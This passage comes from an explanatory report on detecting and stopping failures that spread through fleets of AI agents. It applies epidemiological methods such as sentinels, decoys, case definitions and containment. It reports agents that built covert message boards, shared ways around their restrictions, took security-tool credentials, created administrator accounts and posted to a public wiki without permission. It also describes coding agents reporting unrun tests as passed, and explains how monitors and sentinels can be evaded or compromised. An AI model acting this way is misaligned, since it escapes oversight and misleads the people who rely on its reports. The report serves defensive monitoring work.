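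*SentinelAgent* (2025) has a language model study the system's configuration and list normal and abnormal behaviour for each role. A monitor then looks for departures from the normal behaviour. This could catch a failure whose wording looks harmless. It is probably weakest for agents that coordinate others, because contacting everyone is normal for them.

Gosmar and Dahl did not test whether a sentinel notices a failure passing from agent to agent. A sentinel that reads only messages would also miss the kind of spread in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where the assistants never messaged each other, so it would need to read shared files too.

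### Watched workers

A watched worker triggers a report when it changes, for example when a new standing instruction appears in its memory. It resembles the clinics in a flu surveillance network, and its main drawback is the extra checking.

Checking the same agents every hour can find an outbreak much later than checking a fresh random sample, because rechecking agents that were healthy an hour ago adds little information. If the operator of the example fleet picked 100 average agents and checked them every hour, an outbreak would affect about 100 agents before it reached one of them. With an equally good judge, a fresh random sample of 100 transcripts an hour would find it after about 23 agents were affected. To match the random sample, the watched agents would have to be more than four times as likely as the average agent to be affected early.

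One practical advantage of a fixed set is that the operator can record everything these agents read and automatically compare their memory files after every change, which would be too expensive across the fleet. But the set is worth having only if the operator chooses the agents well.

### Decoys

In computer security, a honeypot is a fake system and a canary credential is a fake password or key. Legitimate users have no reason to touch either, so in theory any contact is a strong sign that something is wrong. Decoys need few resources, since most only log activity. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) dates honeypots for AI attackers to late 2024. Some contain hidden instructions that make an attacking agent reveal or sabotage itself. Using these inside an operator's own fleet seems unwise, because healthy agents might read the instructions and pass them on.

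*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys that contained no hidden instructions. In two early sessions, an agent seeking protected records ignored every decoy because it could reach the records in six requests with a key that had really leaked. After Ghifiardi closed the leak and put a fake key in its place, the agent used the fake key and lost its access in 19 of 20 sessions. None of these agents reached the records, but neither did any of the 20 agents tested with the leak closed and no decoy. The decoy therefore helped detect agents but did not measurably help keep them out, and it worked only when it was directly in the agent's path.

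In a separate test with several agents at once, three lost access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving the fake key. In another test, a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions tried the fake one anyway. Using a decoy is therefore weaker evidence against an AI agent than against a person, and a short suspension makes more sense than a permanent ban. The experiments used one mock system and two small models, so the rates may not carry over to stronger agents.

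*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for how often a decoy works. If an agent picks one credential at random from m real ones and k fakes, and the monitor misses a share β of touches, then:

chance of detection = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

If an affected agent picks at random from nine real credentials and one fake, a monitor that never misses has a 10% chance of catching it. Contagion improves the odds of detecting the outbreak, because each affected agent might take the fake. If all 16 agents affected by hour 12 of the example outbreak chose independently, the chance that at least one took the fake would be 81%. But agents running on the same model may well make the same choice, in which case 16 agents could give little more chance of detection than one. The chance can also fall sharply if something about the real credentials distinguishes them from the fake.

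A decoy can also be an agent, listed in the directory with a plausible name but no job. It would be suited to detecting outbreaks like the one at OpenAI, in which agents explored the network and used what they found. It would probably miss an error that spreads through ordinary work, because nobody sends work to an agent without a job.

### Which agents an outbreak reaches first

A flu study offers a way to choose sentinel agents. *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks* (Christakis and Fowler, 2010) followed 319 randomly chosen Harvard students and 425 students they had named as friends during autumn 2009. The epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6) based on diagnoses by medical staff, but only 3.2 days earlier (2.2 to 4.3) based on symptoms the students reported themselves.

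The well-known two-week figure rests on roughly 60 diagnosed cases, since medical staff diagnosed flu in only 8% of the students, while 32% reported having it. The regular symptom surveys started in late October, nearly two months after the diagnosis records, which may explain some of the difference. The friends fell ill first by both measures.

The reason is that popular people appear on more lists of friends. If people have μ contacts on average, with variance σ², then:

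average number of contacts of a contact = μ + σ²/μ

In a group of 100 agents where 90 have five contacts each and ten have 55, the average is ten and the variance is 225, so a randomly chosen contact has 32.5 contacts on average. More than half of all links lead to the ten agents with 55 contacts. If every agent had exactly ten contacts, the variance would be zero and the method would have no advantage.

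If an agent's early risk is proportional to its number of contacts, the contacts chosen by the friend method are 3.25 times as exposed as the average agent. In the example fleet, a fixed set of them would not quite beat a fresh random sample. A fixed set of the ten busy agents would, because they are 5.5 times as exposed. An operator with a complete contact graph can look up the busy agents directly, so the friend method is mainly useful when the graph is incomplete.

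Flu can pass either way between friends, but a failure passes from the agent that writes to the agent that reads. To find agents that will be affected early, the operator should pick an agent at random and then choose one of its readers. Choosing one of the agents it reads would tend to select widely read agents, which may read little and so may not be affected early.

Christakis and Fowler also found that students whose friends did not know one another caught flu earlier, presumably because they were exposed to several separate groups. Agents that work across teams could be good sentinels for the same reason.

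Monitoring a random group of agents alongside the well-connected group also helps show whether a failure is contagious. A contagious failure should appear among the well-connected agents first, while a faulty update that reaches every agent at once should affect both groups at the same time.

### Greedy placement

The best-connected agents may all connect to the same part of the fleet, so watching all of them can be wasteful. In 2007 Leskovec and colleagues published a method that avoids this and applied it to water networks and blogs. It adds sensors one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves detection given those already chosen.

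The table applies it to ten agents. An outbreak is equally likely to start at any of them, and a sentinel catches it in time if it starts at the sentinel or at an agent whose work the sentinel reads.

| Agent | Reads work by | Starting points covered | Added after choosing C | Added after choosing C and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | A, B, D, E | 5 (chosen) | – | – |
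| D | A, B, C, E | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| F | G | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| G | Nobody | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H | A, F, G | 4 | 3 (chosen) | – |
| I | H | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| J | A, I | 3 | 2 | 2 (chosen) |

C and D tie in the first round, so the operator can choose either. If the operator chooses C, D adds nothing because it covers the same five starting points. H then adds three more (F, G and H itself), and J adds the last two. The first two greedy choices cover eight of the ten starting points, whereas the two busiest readers, C and D, cover five.

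*Social Sensor Placement in Large Scale Networks* (2013) states that the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible benefit for the same number of sensors, provided that adding a sensor never hurts and helps less the more sensors there are already. It also describes a shortcut based on the fact that an agent's added benefit can only shrink from round to round. After choosing C, the operator needs to recalculate only D and H, because H still adds three and no other agent added more than three even in the first round. In the worst case, the shortcut saves no work.

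The guarantee covers the benefit, such as hours saved, and not the detection time itself. Heavey, Cui and colleagues prove in *Provable Sensor Sets for Epidemic Detection over Networks with Minimum Delay* that a placement can meet such a guarantee and still detect an outbreak far later than the best placement. Suppose somebody would notice the example outbreak at hour 48 without sentinels, and the best placement would detect it at hour 6, saving 42 hours. A placement that saved 63% of that would detect it at about hour 21, with roughly 140 agents affected instead of four. In practice the gap may be much smaller. On a hospital contact network, their method cut the average detection time by at most 9% compared with the greedy method and other simple choices.

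An operator could run the same calculation on simulated outbreaks across the whole contact graph and repeat it as work patterns change. Links missing from the graph would leave gaps in coverage.

A sentinel can detect a failure without showing where it started. In the ten-agent example, an alarm at C could mean that the outbreak started at any of five agents. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) chooses observation points both for coverage and to tell different sources of failure apart.

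### Most-read agents

A few widely read agents do most of the spreading, but they can be poor places for sentinels. In the ten-agent example, six agents read A's work and A reads nobody's, so as a watched worker A would cover only outbreaks that start at A. Three agents tie for second most read, and adding any one of them would bring the total to two starting points out of ten.

Agents whose writing is widely read can still do the most damage. If 50 agents read a report and 40% of them adopt the failure in it, that one report creates 20 new cases, as much growth as in the first 13 hours of the example outbreak. It therefore makes sense to use the agents that read the most as watched workers, and to have a reader check what the most-read agents write, ideally before any other agent opens it.

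*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. It scores each agent by its number of links, how often it lies on the shortest path between other agents, and how few steps separate it from the rest, then audits the top 30%. In teams of six workers, one of them malicious, the whole system recovered about 92% of the accuracy lost to attacks. In a fleet of 10,000, though, 30% would be 3,000 agents. A ranking like this can also select agents that duplicate one another, as C and D do.

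### Susceptible workers and resistant readers

No single agent can serve well as both a watched worker and a reader. A watched worker is useful only if it fails as easily as its neighbours, but a reader has to process the same hostile text without being affected by it. A security warning that protects a reader could make a watched worker useless, because the worker would stay healthy while its neighbours failed.

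Watched workers therefore need the same models, instructions and warnings as the agents they represent. Suppose a failure can affect only the 2,000 agents in the example fleet that run on one particular model. If all 100 watched workers ran on other models, none would show it. If the operator assigned them to models in the same proportions as the fleet, 20 would run on the vulnerable model, and the outbreak would reach one of them after affecting about 100 agents. If those 20 also had an extra warning that halved their chance of adopting the failure, it would affect about 200 agents before reaching one of them.

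Papadopoulos and colleagues found that idle agents with no existing task or identity were more susceptible than others. An operator could therefore keep some agents idle as especially sensitive sentinels. Some of their alarms would concern failures that busy agents would ignore, so the operator should check ordinary workers before doing anything drastic.

Deliberately susceptible agents also add to the danger if they can pass a failure on. One way to avoid this is to run a shadow copy of a working agent that receives the same messages and files but whose output isn't sent anywhere. A hundred shadow copies would add about 1% to the example fleet's running costs, and running them on several models would show which models a failure can affect. However, a copy may soon make different choices from the original, and it gets no replies to its own messages.

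### Shared blind spots

Using the fleet's own model as the reader is convenient but could be a serious mistake, because it may miss the same messages that the agents take up. Gemma missed about 16% of the attacks in Gosmar and Dahl's test. Suppose a reader with that miss rate monitors a fleet whose agents take up 40% of the hostile messages they receive. If the reader's mistakes were unrelated to the agents', it would miss 16% of the messages that spread. If it missed only messages that the agents take up, it would miss 16 of every 40 that spread, or 40%.

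Repeating the check would not help much either, since a contagion consists largely of messages that have already fooled one agent after another. Gemma gave identical verdicts when run twice on all 1,000 messages, so a second check by the same model with the same settings added nothing.

This danger is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it directly. Gosmar and Dahl had a third model write the test messages so that neither detector would judge its own text. That made the test fairer, but it also excluded the case an operator should worry about. Using a different model for the reader is a sensible but imperfect precaution.

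### When a sentinel is compromised

Reader agents take in more hostile text than almost any other agent, so operators should expect one to be compromised eventually. A compromised reader could fail to report real cases or falsely flag healthy agents, and its credentials are valuable. In the OpenAI outbreak, agents obtained the credentials of the security tool that had raised the alert.

One precaution is to limit what a sentinel can output. In Gosmar and Dahl's prototype, the language model returned only a risk score for each of five categories, in a format that the software checked. A compromised model could falsify the scores, but it could not pass on an instruction. Starting each check with an empty memory would also stop one bad message from affecting later verdicts, but the sentinel would miss patterns that build up over a conversation.

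*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a common format for alerts and decisions. An agent under suspicion cannot clear an alert about itself, and only the coordinator or a human can lift a restriction the coordinator imposed. Sentinels also send regular signals that they are running. A missing signal is a useful warning, but a compromised sentinel can keep sending them.

Compromised sentries are less able to suppress an alert when several sentries check each message. In the MAS-Shield system, three randomly chosen sentries check each message, and any one of them can send it to a larger panel that votes. If 30% of the available sentries were compromised, all three would be compromised in about 3% of checks. But at least one would be compromised in 66% of checks, and it could overload the panel by escalating every message. All the sentries in the experiments ran on the same model, so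 uncompromised ones might miss the same attacks.

Wang and colleagues assume that attackers control fewer than a third of the auditors. This assumption is reasonable inside a company but not on an open site where agents could volunteer as auditors. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) reports that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered agents on Moltbook, and that nothing prevented mass registration.

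When a watched worker is compromised, the compromise is itself the signal, as long as the operator reads it from protected records. If the compromised sentinel is instead a reader, which checks other agents' traffic, its results are in doubt from the last time the operator knew it was sound. A different model should reread the stored traffic from that period. Until that is done, the operator should treat a lack of alerts from the reader as missing data, and any alerts it did raise as leads that need other evidence.

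## Confirming an alarm, finding the source and stopping the spread

An operator has to investigate an alert from a detector or a sentinel to find out which agents are affected, whether a failure is passing between them and where it came from. The failure may keep spreading in the meantime. Health agencies have the same problem with outbreaks. The CDC's *Lesson 6*, a training guide to outbreak investigation, tells health departments to start suitable control measures, if any are available, before they investigate. An operator can likewise hold back a suspicious file while staff work out whether it did any harm.

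### Deciding what counts as a case

A case definition is a fixed set of criteria for counting someone as ill, usually symptoms plus limits on time, place and person. Suppose some coding agents in the example fleet are reporting tests as passed without running them, and a note in a shared folder recommends this shortcut. The definition could be "any coding agent that has reported an unrun test as passed since Monday 09:00". A case is suspected if the agent's own trace shows no test run, and confirmed if the test server's log, which agents cannot change, also shows none.

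Some agents may pass the shortcut on without having used it yet, as happened with the instruction in the AgentWorm trials. The definition should therefore also cover agents that have written the shortcut into their own memory or messages.

The case definition should not mention the note suspected of causing the failure. The CDC warns that including the suspected exposure in the definition is a common mistake. If the operator counted only agents that had read the note as cases, the note would appear to be the cause even if it wasn't. But a link to a confirmed case is a good reason to isolate an agent as a precaution, so the operator may need one list for containment and a stricter one for finding the cause.

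Early on, a loose definition helps show how far the problem extends. A tight definition works better once the operator is testing an explanation, because false positives can then hide the answer.

Investigators keep a table with one row per case, which the CDC calls a line listing. For agents, each row could record the session, the model version, a hash of the instructions, the task, what the agent had read and when it first failed. The time of the first failure matters more than the time the monitor flagged it, because a monitor that runs once an hour flags an hour's worth of cases together, which makes them appear to have started at the same time.

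### Contagion or common cause

The timing of cases is a first clue to whether they came from a single source or spread from person to person. After a brief exposure to a single source, all the cases appear within one incubation period, usually with a steep rise and a slower fall. Spread from person to person in theory produces a series of increasingly tall peaks, but the CDC notes that few outbreaks follow this pattern.

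With agents, the timing of failures can also be misleading, because many companies release updates in stages, to 1% of a fleet, then 5%, then 25%. A faulty update released this way would produce growth that looks like contagion, so it is worth comparing the line listing with the release log early.

A stronger test compares agents that received the suspect content with similar agents that did not:

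| | Affected | Unaffected | Total | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the note | 60 | 340 | 400 | 15% |
| Did not read it | 8 | 392 | 400 | 2% |

The risk ratio is 15% divided by 2%, or 7.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 15.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the ratio is sensitive to the case definition. A loose definition that added 20 false positives to each group would reduce it to 2.9.

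For a fair comparison, the operator should also watch both groups for the same length of time and count a failure as evidence against the note only if it happened after the agent read the note.

The readers may also differ from the other agents in relevant ways, so the next table splits the same 800 agents by task and model version.

| | Readers affected | Non-readers affected | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
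| Release work on the new model version | 58 of 290 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 2.0 |
| All other agents | 2 of 110 (1.8%) | 3 of 350 (0.9%) | 2.1 |
| Everyone, without matching | 60 of 400 (15%) | 8 of 400 (2%) | 7.5 |

Most of the agents that read the note were doing release work on the new version, and agents doing that work often failed even without reading it. Readers were only about twice as likely to fail as similar agents that hadn't read the note. The confidence interval for this matched ratio runs from 0.9 to 4.4, so the note may have had no effect.

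Without matching, the operator would estimate that the note caused about 52 of the 60 failures among its readers. After matching, the estimate is about 30, and the operator should address the new version whether or not the note also needs attention.

Earlier behaviour is probably one of the best things to match on, since an agent that took shortcuts last week is likely to take them again. But the operator should not match on anything the note could have changed, such as how many tests an agent skipped after reading it, because that would hide part of the note's effect.

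### What observation cannot settle

Matching works only for differences that the operator has recorded. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that this is a basic limit of observational data. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Ian might have jumped because Joey inspired him or because the bridge was collapsing. Or a shared taste for thrills might have led both of them to jump, and also to love roller coasters, which is how they became friends.

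The roller-coaster case is the most difficult. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of his own taste for thrills and, because friends tend to be alike, of Ian's. Ian's taste for thrills predicts whether he will jump, so Joey's jump predicts Ian's even if neither influences the other. Accounting for Ian's past behaviour does not remove the problem, because it reveals that taste only imperfectly.

The direction of links doesn't prove contagion either. Christakis and Fowler, who ran the flu study described earlier, argued in research on obesity that influence should run mainly from the person named as a friend to the person who named them. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found this kind of asymmetry. If an operator sees readers come to resemble writers, but not the reverse, that is only suggestive evidence of contagion.

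Shalizi and Thomas allow an exception if the data include every trait that affects who is linked to whom, or every trait that affects the behaviour. Operators can meet the first condition if a scheduler decides which agent receives which file, using only rules and data that the operator has logged. This no longer holds once agents choose what to read. For example, OpenAI's agents found their message board partly because they were stuck, and being stuck also made them more likely to cheat.

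Moltbook is a real example of similarity that looks like influence. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied 42 of its communities over 18 weeks. Posts became more alike in 23 of them, and in 12 the trend was statistically significant. But agents that stayed active for at least ten weeks did not converge. Newcomers' first posts already resembled their chosen community more than a randomly chosen one (average similarity 0.47 against 0.34), and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also found that commenting on a post had no measurable effect on what a Moltbook agent wrote afterwards.

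*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) estimated selection and influence separately and did find modest influence on how gendered agents' writing was, mainly later in the study. However, these studies concern style and subject matter, and Vaid's experiments leave little doubt that agents can copy a cheat. The Moltbook results are therefore a reason to test for contagion rather than assume it is absent.

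### Withholding the content from a random half

Shalizi and Thomas point out that researchers usually cannot make one person do something to see whether a friend follows, but operators can do something close to this with agents. When the next agents ask for the suspect note, the system can give it to a random half of them and give the others a harmless note of similar length. Because the assignment is random, hidden traits should balance out between the groups.

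If the true rates were 15% and 2%, about 70 agents in each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For rates of 20% and 10%, it would take about 200 in each.

The harmless note matters because the set-up alone can produce apparent contagion. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how far one agent's preferences as an evaluator spread to another. The average score was 0.202 with real evaluators and 0.134 when the researchers replaced them with coin flips. About two thirds of the apparent contagion therefore remained when there were no preferences to spread.

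Agents in the second group might still pick up the shortcut from agents that read the real note, which would make the groups look more alike than they should. Assigning whole teams to one note or the other reduces this problem but requires more agents.

Deliberately giving agents a suspect note is acceptable only if the failure is minor. For more serious failures, the operator can run the test on shadow copies. In the live fleet, the test also partly contains the failure. If each affected agent normally affects two others through the note, withholding half of the deliveries reduces R from 2 to 1, and growth is no longer exponential.

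### What the Contagion Tensor measures

A ready-made contagion score would save the operator much of this work, but the one proposed in *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) measures how unevenly each agent's outputs are distributed across categories, not contagion itself. The score runs from 0, for an even spread, to 1. The tensor is a grid of these scores, one for each combination of input type, agent and time step. Liu divides the average score under a given condition by the average for isolated agents, and reads a ratio above 1 as a sign that the agents are amplifying one another's drift.

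The grid does not record who influenced whom. Two agents that always gave opposite answers would both be far from an even spread and so score highly. In Liu's simulation, isolated agents that received images had ratios of 1.48 to 1.55, slightly higher than the 1.36 to 1.43 for agents that communicated.

Liu also audits the framework's claims about four versions of the ratio and marks three as unverified. The network version could not be distinguished from chance (p = 0.59), the version for mixed media lacked a proper baseline, and the one for effects over time gave values from 0 to 15 in different versions of the experiment.

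The fourth has some support from the five of Liu's 11 conditions that used real models. With text and identical instructions, the ratio was about 1.0, so communication had no measurable effect. With distinct personas, the ratio fell to 0.88. But Liu implemented communication by mixing 30% of the group's average into each agent's distribution, which tends to lower the score by arithmetic alone when agents differ.

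With real images the ratio was 1.72, which Liu counts as support for the simulation. I am not convinced, because the baseline agents worked with text. The real-model tests included no isolated agents that saw the same images, so the images alone could explain the result.

Liu's most convincing finding is that the apparent contagion came from the simulator's design. Communicating agents that received images had an average ratio of 1.40, which fell to 0.87 when Liu switched off the one module that treated images differently. The text results did not change. Operators can check their own tests the same way, by switching off one component that might produce the result and keeping everything else fixed.

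### Tracing the source

Once contagion seems likely, the operator can look for its source. In the earlier example, agent A misread a price of $400 as $40, and the error spread through files and saved memory. Suppose 40 of 1,000 purchasing agents have now used the wrong price, and the contact graph shows three possible carriers.

| Item | Readers affected | Other agents affected | Cases among readers |
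|---|---|---|---|
| Order template | 36 of 900 (4%) | 4 of 100 (4%) | 36 of 40 |
| Price record in team memory | 38 of 100 (38%) | 2 of 900 (0.2%) | 38 of 40 |
| Weekly summary | 12 of 20 (60%) | 28 of 980 (3%) | 12 of 40 |

Nearly every affected agent had read the template, but so had nearly every unaffected agent. Agents that read the weekly summary were affected at the highest rate, but the summary accounts for only 12 cases, perhaps because its author copied the wrong price from the team's memory. The price record accounts for almost all the cases. The CDC describes the same reasoning in an investigation of food poisoning after a company banquet. Of those who ate the beef, 65% fell ill, compared with 11% of those who did not, and 53 of the 57 patients had eaten it.

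Opening the full records of 1,000 agents may take too long. Comparing the affected agents with a sample of healthy ones from the same population is quicker. The CDC advises that more than four healthy subjects per case are rarely worth the effort, so an investigation of 40 affected agents would need at most 160 healthy ones, or 200 records in total.

Investigators can also narrow the search in rounds. In a botulism outbreak in Illinois, a first comparison pointed to a restaurant, a second to one of its sandwiches and a third to the onions in the sandwich. An operator might similarly trace an error to a folder, then to a file, and then to the version that introduced it.

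The operator starts at the price record and follows the contact graph backwards, checking what each author had read. The source is the first agent found that wrote the error without having read it. Here the search ends at agent A, because the supplier's page it read gave the correct price.

Missing links can make this search end at the wrong agent. If the graph does not show that B got the price from A, B looks like the source, and the operator may clean B and leave A to repeat the error. If each hand-off has an 80% chance of being recorded, an investigator can trace a chain of five hand-offs back to its start only about a third of the time. Missing links can also make one outbreak look like several unrelated ones. It is safer to call the result the earliest known case until somebody has checked the servers, accounts and networks that the agents share.

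Missing links also distort the earlier comparison. In the testing note example, suppose the true failure rates were 15% for readers and 2% for non-readers, but a quarter of those recorded as non-readers had seen a copy through an unrecorded channel. The recorded non-readers' failure rate would rise to about 5%, and the risk ratio would fall from 7.5 to 2.9. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence against contagion if the contact graph is missing many links.

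The earliest trace is not always the source. The first note on the OpenAI agents' message board dates from 12 May, but OpenAI found that agents had written a file to the same server on 20 April. The agent behind the May note seems to have thought of the idea itself, so the April file was probably a precursor rather than the source. OpenAI also found cases in training where agents left notes in shared systems for their own use, and other agents found the notes and inferred that they could collaborate. An outbreak like this may have several sources, in which case removing one would not end it.

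### Choosing how to stop it

The operator can act on the agents, the links between them or whatever carries the failure.

| Action | Speed | Cost | Risk of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause every agent | Minutes with a tested switch, days if staff must find every run | All work stops | High if agents restart with the same files and memories |
| Isolate a group | Minutes, if the operator knows the group's links | The group's shared work stops | Low if every affected agent is inside |
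| Block the carrier | Seconds for one file, longer for a whole channel | Agents lose a file or service | High if copies exist or agents find another channel |
| Clean saved memory | Hours, because someone must decide what to remove | Agents may lose useful notes | High if agents can reread the carrier, otherwise low |

These ratings are my estimates, but OpenAI's response in July 2026 illustrates several of them. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Staff reported that all work using the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, but they then found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A company can pause everything quickly only if it has an up-to-date list of what is running.

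Blocking a carrier is often the best first step because it is quick and easy to reverse. If one file accounts for 80% of transmission and R is 2, blocking it reduces R to 0.4 and the outbreak dies out. But agents may replace the carrier, as OpenAI's did when they built a new board two days after the July clean-up.

The order of these steps matters because agents cleaned while the carrier is still available can pick up the failure again. It makes more sense to block the carrier first, then isolate the affected agents, copy their memories as evidence, clean the agents, and restart them a few at a time.

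Missing even a few affected agents can undo a clean-up. If 250 agents are affected and the clean-up misses 2% of them, five remain. With a doubling time of three hours, the outbreak would return to 250 agents in about 17 hours. If the operator had also cut R to 0.4, those five would lead to only about three more cases on average.

The CDC recommends continued surveillance after control measures begin. New cases throughout the population suggest that the measures are not working, while cases in only a few places suggest that responders missed those places. Failed attempts to use a blocked channel are also worth counting. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package server less than 12 hours after it came online, so the block was working at that point, but something was still testing it.

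### OpenAI's alert and pause rules

As described earlier, OpenAI's August 2026 rules set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes. Staff are also expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The most severe alerts, such as those for breaches of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the paged staff may end the experiment.

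OpenAI was still developing software to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and tools to halt runs across the company by workload type, agent or evaluation. It also planned to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

On 27 June, the on-call staff found a real message board and judged that the run could continue. The new pause rule changes the default by making the decision depend on whether the alert is false. Uncertainty about how much a real finding matters is no longer a reason to let the run continue. OpenAI's planned list of escalation triggers also includes unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

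The table shows how much an outbreak would grow if notification and checking each took the full 30 minutes. For comparison, it shows the growth over the five hours and 34 minutes between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the runs.

| Doubling time | Growth in one hour | Most agents affected at the flag to stay under 1,000 | Growth in 5 hours 34 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 64-fold | 15 | Reaches nearly the whole fleet |
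| 1 hour | 2-fold | 500 | 47-fold |
| 3 hours | 26% | 793 | 3.6-fold |
| 3 days | 1% | 990 | 6% |

An hour is quick enough for the example fleet, where the number of affected agents doubles every three hours. If the number doubles every ten minutes, an hour is quick enough only if 15 or fewer agents are affected when the flag comes. Operators who expect such fast spread need an automatic pause that staff can lift afterwards.

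### Weighing the cost of false stops

Automatic pauses also stop healthy agents, and because real outbreaks are rare, most alarms may be false. A stop costs the same whether or not the alarm is real, but it prevents harm only if the alarm is real. It is therefore worthwhile when:

chance that the alarm is real > cost of the stop / harm it would prevent

As a rough example, suppose that repairing an affected agent takes 20 agent-hours and that each action would halt the spread for the hour staff need to check the alarm. At the 250-agent deadline in the example fleet, an hour's delay would add about 65 affected agents, or 1,300 agent-hours of repairs. With a ten-minute doubling time and 16 agents affected, it would add about 900 agents, or 18,000 agent-hours.

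| Action for one hour | Assumed cost | Worthwhile if the chance of a real outbreak exceeds (3-hour doubling) | Same, for 10-minute doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one file | 50 agent-hours | 4% | 0.3% |
| Isolate 400 agents | 400 agent-hours | 31% | 2% |
| Pause all 10,000 agents | 10,000 agent-hours | Never | 56% |

If one alarm in eight is real, as in the earlier example of hourly checks, the operator should block the file immediately for both the fast and the slower outbreak. Isolating 400 agents would be justified for the fast outbreak, but for the slower one the operator should wait for more evidence. An action that stopped only half of the spread would be justified only at about twice the probability that the alarm is real.

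The calculation leaves out harm to other people, which can matter far more than repairs. If an alarm indicates that agents are breaking into another company's systems, a pause is justified even if the alarm is probably false. The calculation also leaves out the harm from interrupting an agent halfway through a task. Stopping an agent while it moves customer records between databases could damage the data, so a pause should let agents finish or undo such a step unless the step itself could spread the failure or harm someone.

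## Detecting spread that crosses organisations

An operator can pause its own agents and read their records, but it can't do either with another company's agents. When a failure spreads through a public website, a document two companies share or a request to an outside agent, each organisation has only part of the evidence.

| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own agents | Instructions, reasoning and tool calls | What other developers' agents read and write on the same site |
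| Cloud host | How much traffic a customer sends, and usually where | The content of encrypted traffic and its purpose |
| Company running a gateway or directory for agents | Requests that pass through it | Agents that connect directly |
| Site owner | Every edit, with its time and network address | Who runs the agents and what their instructions are |
| Outsider | Public text, edit histories and any public logs | Private messages, reasoning, and agents that read without writing |

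Protocols such as MCP and A2A have no central operator that sees all the traffic, because anyone can run a server.

### The agents on DseWiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three co-authors published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Roughly 17,000 of the posts were on DseWiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and the rest were on other sites. DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the past decade.

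The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five rounds of questions. OpenAI meant them to read the web but not post to it. They found a way to leave text on the wiki, where they shared answers, useful links and ways around their restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | Days since first post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | 0 | Agents made their first successful post on DseWiki |
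| 2 June | 9 | A moderator noticed the posts and began deleting them |
| 16 June | 23 | Activity jumped, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 21 June | 28 | Network addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki |
| 22 June | 29 | Editing stopped, apart from a flurry on 1 and 2 July |
| 26 June | 33 | Thirty-three addresses linked to OpenAI visited |
| Late August | About 95 | The researchers found the posts |
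| 4 September | 103 | The researchers published their findings |

The moderator noticed the posts 19 days before anyone at OpenAI appears to have visited the wiki. But from the wiki's side, the posts looked like spam on one neglected site. Deleting them did not stop the agents, which made backup copies.

The outside researchers were looking for agents in general. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes their account of the search, which began after the Hugging Face attack. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of software might let an agent with read-only access leave text. Its suggestions included early wikis, and they used a script to explore each suggestion.

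People outside OpenAI had no access to its records, so they had to infer who ran the agents. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reports that about half of the agents' names suggested a link to OpenAI and that the agents worked faster than people could. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* rightly calls names and cloud addresses suggestive rather than conclusive, since anyone can pick such a name and Azure has many customers. Visits from OpenAI's own network were stronger evidence. OpenAI later confirmed that it ran the agents, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

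The Next Web also argues that no automated monitoring caught the activity, but this is less certain because OpenAI has not explained what led people on its network to the wiki in June. The editing stopped the day after their first visit, which suggests that somebody at OpenAI intervened, although the tests may simply have ended.

Seetharaman and Satter's sources said in September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which is hard to reconcile with visits in June. Perhaps the visitors did not tell senior staff. If so, it was the same problem as with the internal message board, where findings stayed within the teams that made them. The 33 addresses visited DseWiki the day before on-call staff decided to let the run behind the port-sweep alert continue.

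OpenAI first said it could not comment on a report it had not seen. The next day it acknowledged the incident and said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be covered in research publications. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it quickly. It disputed that the agents' attempts to tamper with the wiki were hacking. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

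In the DseWiki case, the carrier was outside OpenAI's control. Any agent that could browse the web could have read the pages, and OpenAI would have had no record of it. But the confirmed agents all belonged to OpenAI, so the case does not show a failure passing from one company's agents to another's.

### The search for further sites

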